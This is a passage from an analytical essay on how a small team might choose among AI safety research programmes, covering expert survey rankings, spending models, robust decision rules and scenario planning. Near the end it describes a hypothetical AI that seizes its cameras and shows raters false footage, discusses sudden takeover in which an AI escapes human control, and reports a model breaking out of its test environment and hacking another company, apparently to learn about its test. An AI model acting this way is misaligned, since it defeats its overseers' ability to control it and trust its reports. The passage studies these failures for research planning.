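| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
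| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 49 | Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 7 |
| 59 | Theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
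| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Six of the top ten areas are about evaluating dangerous abilities, while theory of machine learning fills the bottom places. Programme A's tests for deception rank third. Hardware for verification, one part of C, ranks 49th, and a kind of theory close to B ranks 59th. Taken at face value, these rankings favour A, but the survey's questions and scope give A an advantage. Two years is a short time for a theory to prove useful, 100 deaths is far from extinction, and the survey left out governance, which is most of C.

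The exact order means little. If one of the three people who gave the top area 5 for importance had given it 4, it would have fallen to third. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would move access control from 44th to 48th. The scores also understate differences between areas, because one that everybody considered worthless would still get 1 out of 25 for promise. The result for hidden abilities is more reliable than most, because 16 people rated its importance and they agreed unusually closely. Opinions on verification hardware varied widely.

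Different people rated different areas, so an area may have scored higher only because its specialists were more enthusiastic. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had written key papers in each area, and because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. Given this recruitment, it is unsurprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

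The ranking omits tests of how well AI can do AI research because they received too few ratings. This omission now looks serious, because METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work later moved forecasts by years.

The scores also don't account for the possibility that work does harm. One respondent worried that the top-ranked area, predicting new abilities, would help companies build more capable systems as well as safer ones. If work has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if the work were certain to help. When it's unclear whether work would help or harm, that uncertainty can matter more than any plausible difference in tractability.

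O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier overviews, including the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025), describe areas of research without ranking them. An unranked list is easier for people with different priorities to accept, but it doesn't help a team that can run only one programme.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, lists the most important and the most cost-effective work separately. The cost-effective work is mostly shared resources, assessment methods and ways to respond to incidents. The most important work tends to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and much of it is among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern in security, where respondents thought several areas were very important but too large to tackle with $10 million over two years. For these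 areas they recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. That advice is useful to a government, but a six-person team should probably choose something smaller.

### Jones's model of total spending

The three-factor formula compares problems but does not show how much a society should spend on any of them. The economist Charles Jones addresses that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). His main calculation counts only people alive today. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's income per person.

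In Jones's model, people give up some consumption during a dangerous period to lower a single risk of extinction at the end of it. If they spend a share s of their income on this, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = E × δ × V,

where E is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With E = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

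His full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1%, the dangerous period lasts ten years and spending can remove at most half the risk. Spending one year's entire gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year.

| Change to the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
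|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Some weight on future people, as many as are alive today | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the combinations, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

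The recommended figures look too high for the inputs, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120 = 0.4 years, a quarter of what it costs. The calculation appears to compare ten years of spending with the loss of one year's consumption. If all ten years were counted, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero, and it would take a 10% risk to justify spending 15.8%.

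The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10%, although that question also covered losses short of extinction. Very large spending may therefore still be justified, but only for people who think the risk is well above 1% or who give weight to future generations. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

### Thorstad's critique of the stakes

Many people who work on existential risk give weight to future generations, which can make their estimates of importance enormous. Bostrom assumed that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives and calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million of them. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude, because they treat the total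 risk over all of history as something people can change today, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and assume that the population stays as large as resources allow.

The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends on the risk in later centuries. Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points. If humanity would last another million years after surviving this century, the project adds 1,000 years in expectation. But if every century has the same risk r, it adds only 0.001/r centuries, which is ten years when r is 1% and six months when r is 20%. A high risk in every century therefore makes this project less valuable, although people usually cite high risk as a reason to work on the problem.

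Thorstad's earlier working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), applies this to a published estimate of the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favourable of the estimate's three models, the programme costs at most $5 per year of life saved. If it lowers risk only this century and the total risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad puts the figure for leading global health charities at about $100. He also objects that the estimate multiplies separate guesses for related quantities, since a more dangerous future contains fewer people to save.

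Thorstad cites projections in which birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. If so, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with 5 × 10¹⁶ in a scenario from the philosopher William MacAskill.

Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, answered these points in the comments on the forum version of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agrees that continuing high risk lowers the value of a reduction in one century, and says he made the same point in his book. But he denies that Bostrom's project has to make the distant future safe by itself, because there only has to be some chance that humanity becomes safe for other reasons. Nautiluses have survived for 500 million years, and a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long gives humanity an expected 1.25 million years, more than the million years the biosecurity estimate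 assumed.

The same reasoning weakens the argument from population. A one-in-a-million chance of MacAskill's scenario adds 50 billion lives to the expected total, more than the demographers' whole projection. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly complains that Thorstad doesn't allow enough for uncertainty about which model is right.

Ord's reply successfully defends the expected values, but it makes them depend on small chances of extremely long futures, for which there is hardly any evidence. He acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that a better criticism would be to distrust expected value itself in such cases. The dispute does not affect Jones's main calculation, which counts only people alive today.

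The dispute matters a great deal to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria, but less to the team, because a lower value for the future reduces the payoffs of A, B and C alike unless one of them has more lasting effects. In Thorstad's model, a small cut in risk that continues in every later century is worth about 1/r times as much as the same cut in this century alone, or five times as much when r is 20% and a hundred times as much when r is 1%. If inspection bodies based on Programme C would keep reducing risk for centuries, while tests of present models would soon be obsolete, the team should rate C higher than it does in its table.

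## Choosing options that do acceptably in many futures

Better estimates of the payoffs would still leave the team without probabilities it can defend. It could instead look for a programme that does acceptably whichever scenario occurs. There are three well-known rules for this, and none of them needs probabilities:

- *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst payoff is highest.
- *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff in a scenario and the payoff of the best option there.
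- *Robust satisficing* means deciding what payoff is good enough, then choosing the option that reaches this level in the widest range of scenarios.

| Programme | Payoffs in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | Worst payoff | Regrets in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | Largest regret | Scenarios with a payoff of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety of present designs | 10, 1, 4 | 1 | 0, 8, 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B: theory for future designs | 0, 9, 3 | 0 | 10, 0, 3 | 10 | 1 |
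| C: verification of agreements | 4, 4, 6 | 4 | 6, 5, 0 | 6 | 3 |

All three rules select C, provided that a payoff of 4 is good enough. If the scenarios are equally likely, this caution lowers the expected value only slightly, from 5 for A to 4.67 for C. For a team member who gives scenario 1 a probability of 60%, it lowers the expected value much more, from 7 to 4.4.

Which programme robust satisficing favours depends on the level set as acceptable. At levels above 1 and up to 4, only C passes in every scenario. At level 6, each programme passes in exactly one scenario, so the rule can't choose between them. Above 9, only A passes in any scenario.

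Maximin has a different weakness because it ignores everything except the worst case. If A's payoff in scenario 1 were 1,000 instead of 10, the team would still choose C. A single bad scenario can also determine the choice, however unlikely it is. If the team added a column for early arrival by new methods, with payoffs of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, A would have the best worst-case payoff, and the team would choose it instead of C.

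With minimax regret, the choice between two programmes can depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose a colleague proposes Programme D, a crash effort that would yield 13 in scenario 1 and nothing in the others. Adding D raises C's largest regret from 6 to 9, while A's stays at 8. D's own largest regret is 9, so the team would reject D but switch from C to A.

Maximin and minimax regret at least avoid the problem of how to divide the future into scenarios. Splitting scenario 2 in two changes neither the worst payoffs nor the largest regrets, but it can change the result of robust satisficing. With the acceptable level set at 6, B would then pass in two of the four scenarios, while A and C would pass in one each.

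### Robust Decision Making

Three columns are too few to show that a programme is robust. Robust Decision Making, a method that researchers at RAND developed around 2000, uses computer simulations to test options against hundreds or thousands of futures. As Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the aim is to improve decisions without first having to improve predictions.

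An early example concerned climate policy. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as taxing carbon. Economic theory suggests that subsidies are inefficient compared with taxes unless markets fail in some way. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how the study worked:

1. *Build a model.* Robalino and Lempert simulated a population of varied energy users. The users' choices affected the economy and government policy, which in turn affected their later choices.
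2. *List the options.* These were a carbon tax alone, subsidies alone, and both together.
3. *Generate futures.* Some inputs were well known, such as the concentration of carbon in the atmosphere before industry (280 parts per million). Others had only a plausible range, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth. There were far too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the choice and held the others at their average values.
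4. *Calculate regret.* They compared each option with the best option in the same future.
5. *Look for the conditions under which an option fails.* The tax alone could do worse than the combination if users had different preferences and one of two other things was true. Either the new technologies brought increasing returns to scale, or people learned about them by adopting them.
6. *Revise.* The analyst searches the full range of futures for counterexamples, uses them to design better options or pick more informative futures, and repeats the analysis.

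Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for an economy that breaks the textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large, so a government could use the result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

The team can carry out the last two steps by hand. Programme A fails in scenario 2 because its tests work only on current designs. Suppose the team could build tests that also worked on new designs, raising A's payoff in that scenario from 1 to 4. A's worst payoff would then equal C's, and its largest regret would be 5, less than C's 6. Improving A in this way would help the team more than arguing about which of the three rules is right.

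A full computer analysis would be much harder, because nobody has an accepted model of how a research project changes the risk of extinction. Climate researchers, by contrast, can build on measurements and established physics. If the equations are guesses, running them 10,000 times shows only what follows from the guesses. The method can also test options only against futures that the model can produce. Its developers encourage participants to keep suggesting new futures and strategies, which reduces unawareness but can't remove it.

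### Planning with a few scenarios

Scenario planning is an older and simpler method. Planners at Royal Dutch Shell developed it to manage long-term investments when oil prices and politics were very uncertain. They described two to four possible futures in detail and asked how a project would do in each. Part of the purpose was to make managers question their assumptions, so the scenarios didn't have to cover everything that might happen.

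Convergence Analysis recommends this approach for AI governance. Its researchers start with strategic parameters, which are features of the world that affect which policies work, such as how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Taking three possible values for each of these two parameters gives nine scenarios, which a person can examine one at a time. In practice, people can usually reason this way about no more than four to six parameters.

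Several groups have already reached this limit. Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their parameters gave 486 combinations, so they examined each parameter separately, which can hide important interactions. For example, when each parameter is considered alone, slow progress may look better than fast progress, and easy safety problems better than hard ones. But if the safety problems are easy, fast progress may be better, because people would enjoy the benefits of AI sooner.

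Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters with 47 values between them, which made 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts for forecasts on each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of answers. Four is a manageable number, but Convergence Analysis points out that the scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts behind them. This method therefore doesn't solve the problem for people who turned to scenarios because they distrusted expert forecasts.

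A third group, Clarke and colleagues, mapped how 26 parameters affect one another and the risk of catastrophe. A strategist can use the map to trace directly how a policy affects that risk. But the map takes a lot of work to draw, and a simple causal diagram is unlikely to describe such an unprecedented situation correctly.

The team's table is ordinary scenario planning, with the usual weakness that its results depend on which scenarios someone chose to include. A small set of scenarios is most useful for finding out why a plan might fail. It is much less useful as evidence that a plan is robust, because the people who write the plan and the people who choose the scenarios often share assumptions.

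### Plans that change with events

A plan can also be robust because people are ready to change it. In adaptive planning, they start with one course of action, choose signposts to watch for, and decide in advance what to do if one appears.

Programme C shows why this can be valuable. Its payoffs assume that some government will admit inspectors. Suppose there is a 35% chance that every government refuses, in which case C is worth only 1 in every scenario. With the scenarios equally likely, C's expected value falls to 0.65 × 4.67 + 0.35 × 1 = 3.38. If the team instead spends its first two months approaching governments and switches to A if they all refuse, it will still have 34 of its 36 months for A, which would then be worth about 4.72. This plan's expected value is 0.65 × 4.67 + 0.35 × 4.72 = 4.69. Keeping A available therefore adds about 1.3 points for a team that starts with C, although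 with the scenarios equally likely, the team would do slightly better to choose A from the beginning.

The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a simple measure of flexibility in 1972. The robustness of an initial decision is the share of acceptable long-term plans that it leaves open. If the team can think of ten acceptable plans, and hiring general machine-learning engineers leaves six open while hiring inspection specialists leaves three, the scores are 0.6 and 0.3. The measure needs no forecasts, but it gives every acceptable plan the same weight, even if the team is far more likely to need some than others.

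Good signposts for changing a plan are hard to find. In their review, Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than 50% of AI research. Planners who had assumed that advanced AI would arrive late would then need to reconsider. But Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating such events as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and when a system reaches one, people disagree about what it means.

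METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. That figure does not measure the share of research that AI has automated, so planners waiting for the 50% trigger could disagree about whether AI had reached it. Companies also keep much of the relevant evidence secret. If a team can see a signpost only when it is time to act, it must prepare beforehand and accept that it will waste some of that work.

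### What researchers have done for AI

No published study appears to apply the full Robust Decision Making process, from modelling to revision, to priorities in AI safety research. The closest work uses the method's ideas without its calculations.

Sarma and colleagues divide policies according to how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon, and waiting to see how workers are affected makes sense mainly if it arrives late. Other investments should be useful in both cases. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination. These should also remain useful if new methods replace present ones, because they are not tied to one type of system.

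This list is plausible, but Sarma and colleagues support it with arguments from a review of existing work and did not simulate how each investment would perform. They also concede that many of the preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible forecasts. Any preparation that would not be ready if AI arrived in two years is not robust across timelines, even if it would be useful at every later date.

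The list gives the team some support for both A and C. The recommended abilities include testing AI systems, but only with tests that are not tied to present designs. Verification would support international coordination, although a forum whose members won't admit inspectors is of little use for verification.

A second RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), applies similar thinking to national security. Frelinger and Mueller worry that states will race towards AGI because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep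 as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Choosing options that do acceptably in many futures combines the caution of maximin with the value of flexibility. But a policy that looks robust to one country may look threatening to another. If rivals can't tell defensive preparations from an attempt to gain an advantage, they may speed up their own programmes. An analysis would therefore have to include their reactions.

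A more ambitious proposal from 2026 is to build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of possible futures for AI governance. Think tanks could adapt the model, search for conditions under which their plans fail and prepare responses. This could be useful for questions about supply chains or elections, where there is some evidence to put into a model. But if organisations all relied on one model, they might all make the same mistakes instead of different ones.

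The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They want policymakers to strengthen society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. This approach would suit a government that distrusts every forecast. It works best for harms such as cyberattacks, from which people can recover and learn.

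Resilience works less well against extinction, which leaves nobody to recover. Choosing between kinds of resilience also takes some view of what is likely, because no government can prepare for everything. Sarma and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think being caught unprepared by a dangerous ability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too early. But they also admit that, taken to extremes, this reasoning can justify almost any level of spending. Deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is, as well as how bad it would be.

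### Do the probabilities come back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar doubt about robust satisficing itself. They think its appeal comes from a reasonable worry about advice like that of the philosopher John Broome, who tells policymakers to make their best guess at the probabilities and then maximise expected value. The worry is that an option that looks best on one guess may do terribly on others that the evidence also allows. For example, A is best if the scenarios are equally likely, but it comes last if scenario 2 has a probability of 60% and the others have 20% each.

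One cautious response is to choose the programme whose lowest expected value is highest. If each scenario has a probability of at least 20%, this is programme C, whose expected value never falls below 4.4. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule gives too much weight to the most extreme probabilities and none to the moderate ones. They are more interested in how much of the set of probabilities supports each option.

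There are two ways to measure this. The domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, favours the option with the highest expected value over the largest part of the set. Robust satisficing favours the option whose expected value is good enough over the largest part. The figures below treat equal areas of the set as equally important.

| Share of the set on which the programme... | A | B | C |
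|---|---|---|---|
| has the highest expected value | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| has an expected value of at least 4.4 | 77% | 30% | 100% |
| has an expected value of at least 5 | 46% | 12% | 6% |

The domain criterion favours A. Robust satisficing favours C at a level of 4.4 and A at a level of 5.

Calculating these shares requires deciding how large each part of the set is, and giving equal areas equal weight looks very much like calling every assignment of probabilities equally probable. Savage saw that this would undermine the exercise, because a team that gives each assignment a probability of being correct can average them to get one ordinary probability for each scenario. Here the average is one third each, so the team should maximise expected value and choose A.

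In answer, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the averaging makes sense only if exactly one assignment in the set is correct and the team doesn't know which. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold instead that when the evidence is vague, the correct state of belief is the whole vague set. On that view, the size of a part of the set isn't a probability, so there is nothing to average.

Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this will persuade. Writers on deep uncertainty often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that there are correct ones to know. The answer also fails for the more common form of the method, in which analysts count futures instead of probability assignments. Exactly one future will happen, so counting them all equally is hard to distinguish from giving them equal probability. Rosenhead and his colleagues acknowledged that their own measure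 gives the same result as treating all the possibilities as equally likely and valuing acceptable outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0.

The objection matters less when one option does acceptably in every future. At a level of 4.4, C scores 100% however the team measures the set, so the result doesn't depend on hidden probabilities. Those probabilities become important when every option fails in at least one future, as at a level of 5. This will usually happen in a full analysis with thousands of futures, because few options do acceptably in all of them.

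### Why settle for good enough?

It is also unclear why the team should look for a programme that is good enough in many futures instead of one that is best in many. Herbert Simon had a good reason to accept the first satisfactory option, because searching for a better one takes time. But someone who uses robust satisficing already knows all the options and compares them.

The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that a person may sometimes choose a satisfactory option even when they could have a better one without giving anything up. Mogensen and Thorstad don't need this claim. They suggest treating robust satisficing as a requirement for a good choice. People can then use other grounds to choose among the options that meet it, for instance by rejecting any option that is worse than another in every respect.

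Their positive argument comes from voting theory. They treat each assignment of probabilities as a voter. The domain criterion then resembles plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate.

Plurality voting can go wrong when similar candidates split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If supporters of the mixture divide equally between two versions of it, the tax wins with 40% to each version's 30%. The domain criterion can go wrong in the same way. A has the highest expected value on 57% of the set, but if the team listed three almost identical versions of A, each might be best on only 19%, and C would win with 23%. Any programme can be divided like this, so the result depends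 on how the team writes its list.

Approval voting avoids the problem if the standard for approval is fixed. If an expected value of 4.4 is good enough, adding another version of A doesn't make C any less acceptable. A standard based on regret isn't fixed in this way, because a new option can raise the regret of all the others, as in the example of Programme D. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the usual practice in Robust Decision Making of defining a satisfactory option as one with low regret.

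Lempert and his colleagues defend regret on the grounds that decision-makers don't want their choice to look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern less weight, especially for global catastrophes. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, regret would be zero for every option, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Regret is therefore a poor measure of what people want to avoid.

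A government can set a fixed standard more easily than the team can. A government might decide that a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. But the team's payoffs are small reductions in a much larger risk, and there is no natural point at which such a reduction is good enough. Under the figures used earlier to estimate A's payoff, the difference between a level of 4 and a level of 6 is two thousandths of a percentage point of existential risk. A funder could impose a minimum, but it would need a reason for its choice, which could determine which programme wins.

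Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that their argument compares approval voting only with plurality voting. Other voting systems don't need a standard of acceptability, and one of them might do better than approval voting. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest remaining obstacle to defending robust satisficing. The voting argument gives the team a good reason not to count only the futures in which an option does best, but it doesn't show that counting the futures in which it does acceptably is the best alternative.

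### Rules of thumb for institutions

Some of these difficulties look less serious if nobody expects the methods to define the right choice. Thorstad argues in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that the methods are practical procedures to help institutions decide. In this respect they resemble the simple rules that individuals use, though they take far more work.

*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a short version of the argument, uses the example of a flood wall on the Thames in London. Planners wanted a wall that would last until 2100. Parts of the city could flood if they built it too low, and building it too high would waste taxpayers' money. Climate models could not reliably predict local water levels that far ahead. Planners in this position can test different walls against many combinations of water levels and urban development, then use the results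 to think of better designs.

Thorstad points out that such methods have the typical features of a heuristic. They ignore much of the available information and draw only some of the possible conclusions from the rest. They also guide the whole decision process, including which futures to model and when to look for new options, whereas much of traditional decision theory covers only the final choice.

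One reply to people who ask why institutions don't simply maximise expected value is that, even if the right choice is the one with the highest expected value, calculation may not be the best way to find it. A detailed probability model can be very expensive, and it may mislead when there is little evidence to fit it to. Many reputable consultants refuse to build one under these conditions because they could not make it reliable.

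Others complain that the methods only repackage old rules. Info-gap decision theory, for example, starts with a best guess and measures how wrong that guess could be before an option stops being good enough. Suppose the team's best guess is that the three scenarios are equally likely, and the team counts an expected value of 4 as good enough. Suppose also that scenarios 1 and 3 stay equally likely as the probability of scenario 2 changes. If scenario 2 becomes more likely, A is good enough until that probability reaches 50%, while C is good enough at any probability. B has an expected value of exactly 4 at the best guess, so it stops being good enough if scenario 2 becomes any less likely. Critics call this a form of maximin. Thorstad answers that the methods are new mainly in their earlier steps, where people build the model and search for options.

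But his reading makes evidence more important, because a heuristic is worth using if it tends to produce good results. Mogensen and Thorstad admit in their joint paper that nobody has seen the long-run results of these methods. Existing tests examine how decision-makers use and perceive them today. Evidence suggests that traditional methods often fail under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't show that Robust Decision Making does better than other alternatives to them.

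Thorstad thinks the methods suit large institutions partly because such institutions can afford mathematical modelling and long consultations. A six-person team can't afford these, but it can look for the conditions under which each programme fails and change the programme to address them. For example, it might design tests that work on more than one kind of AI. A government or large funder could pay for a fuller analysis and let many teams use it, though each team would still have to decide what counts as good enough for its own work.

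## Which scenarios to work on, and when

The team could pick one scenario and do whatever would help most there, instead of looking for a programme that does acceptably in every scenario. The value of working on a scenario is its probability multiplied by the difference that a unit of effort makes in it, so the most likely scenario isn't always the best choice. People who work on AI strategy often call this difference "leverage".

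Suppose one scenario has a probability of 10%, and a researcher-year of suitable work would cut existential risk there by 0.05 percentage points. Another has a probability of 50%, but a researcher-year would cut the risk there by only 0.005 points. The expected reductions are 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 points and 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 points, so the unlikely scenario is twice as good a target. (These figures are invented, and far more generous than the ones behind the team's payoffs.)

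The same thing can happen in the team's table. If scenario 1 has a probability of 30% and the other two have 35% each, the expected value is 4.75 for A, 4.70 for C and 4.20 for B. Programme A ranks first because of its payoff of 10 in scenario 1, although scenario 1 is now the least likely.

### How the argument can go wrong

Leverage is harder to estimate than probability because nobody observes how much a researcher-year reduced the risk of extinction, whereas forecasters eventually find out whether AI arrived by a given date. In the invented example, the unlikely scenario loses all of its advantage if the true reduction there is 0.025 points instead of 0.05, and an error of that size would not be surprising.

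Choosing the scenario with the highest estimated value of working on it tends to select an overestimate. Suppose ten scenarios are equally good targets, and each estimate is independently as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 99.9%, so the highest one is almost certainly too high.

The best choice of scenario also depends on what other researchers choose. Under the logarithmic returns used earlier, doubling the work on the unlikely scenario halves the value of an extra researcher-year there, which removes its advantage. If the work quadruples instead, an extra researcher-year is worth twice as much on the likelier scenario. This could easily happen in a small field where everyone has read the same argument.

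Work for one scenario may also be useless or harmful in the others. If the work for the 10% scenario raised the risk in the 50% scenario by 0.005 points, the expected harm would be 0.0025 points, enough to cancel the advantage. This could happen, for example, if campaigners name a year for the arrival of AI and it passes without incident, because the public may then stop listening to them and to everyone associated with them (Ord, *Broad Timelines*, 2026).

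Sudden takeover is a difficult case for the leverage argument. In this scenario, one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than everything around it and escapes human control. If AI progress is gradual, other dangers become relatively more important, such as political instability or a bad society that people can no longer change.

Researchers could still defend a focus on sudden takeover by arguing that it is easier to prevent than a permanently bad society. Enough technical research would probably make AI safe, even if the amount needed is very large. Avoiding a permanently bad society might take international institutions much stronger than any that have ever existed, and perhaps no amount of research could create them. So it's at least plausible that researchers should concentrate on sudden takeover even if they think it unlikely. But this comparison of tractability needs much more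 study, and technical researchers have an obvious motive for concluding that technical problems are the tractable ones. It would be unwise to commit most of a field to sudden takeover on this basis.

### Fixing a scenario so that analysis can proceed

A strategist can also choose a scenario because it makes strategic questions easier to answer. In nearcasting, strategists answer these questions by assuming that transformative AI (AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting, in which analysts estimate who would win an election if it took place today.

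A strategist writing a nearcast might assume that one company could build transformative AI within a year, and that it trains its models by rewarding behaviour people approve of. The strategist might also assume that the company could hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a competitor releasing something similar. The strategist can then ask what the company should test before release and how long it should wait. The strategist could not answer these questions usefully without specifying the kind of AI and the date.

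One argument for nearcasting is that its assumptions are most likely to hold if AI arrives soon, when people would have the least time to work things out and earlier research would therefore have more leverage. Strategists can also repeat the exercise every few years and see how their advice changes, though this is poorer feedback than election analysts get from checking their estimates against results.

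Recent evidence for these assumptions is mixed. Some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which gives some support to the idea that present methods will be enough. But if the world were still much like today's a year before transformative AI, it would then have to change extremely suddenly, and METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that large changes begin earlier. Long delays also seem to set a company back further than before. If its rivals now progress twice as fast as they did a year ago, a company would lose as much ground in a 12-month delay as it would have lost in 24 months at the earlier pace.

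Other plans assume a particular level of political will. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) covers Daniel Kokotajlo's "Plan A", a verified agreement between the United States and China that is meant mainly to buy time and would require a lot of political will. A plan for a world with little political will would have to rely on measures that a company could adopt alone, without a treaty. Separating the two cases keeps people from rejecting a plan that is good for one because it would fail in the other.

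However, political will isn't fixed, and a plan may be valuable partly because it persuades governments to act. Plan A is also not a prediction, and Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues. For the team, Plan A makes Programme C more valuable if a deal is possible, but it is no reason to consider scenario 3 more likely.

In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano looks for training methods that would work in the worst plausible case, rather than predicting what AI will look like. He wants to rule out an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method, tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces such an AI, and changes the method if he succeeds.

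His simplest example is an AI that predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans that would get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and shows people pleasant but false footage, which they rate more highly than any real outcome. Christiano then considers giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they have missed, and looks for a story in which that fails too. He also tests the stories themselves, and had to revise one because it required a computer to simulate in full detail a world that included the computer itself, which is impossible.

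This standard is much higher than requiring a method to work in practice, but Christiano thinks the research may be easier in some ways. It's often quicker to think of one failure than to find out how a system usually behaves, and researchers can study simple, extreme cases. The results should also hold for designs that nobody has built yet, which makes the approach attractive for Programme B. He guessed that the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story was 25% to 50%, and admitted that this guess rested largely on optimistic intuitions.

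The worst-case method doesn't account for how likely each failure is, so a researcher could spend years ruling out a failure that would never happen and reject a method that would have worked. Critics also object that real neural networks don't learn anything as simple as the systems in the stories. Christiano replies that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complex reasoning.

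Events can support individual failure stories more easily than they can support the method as a whole. According to 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, apparently to get information about the test. This makes stories about AI systems that interfere with their own evaluation more credible, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a training method that survives every such story. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, so he wanted experiments to run alongside theory.

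### Early work and late work

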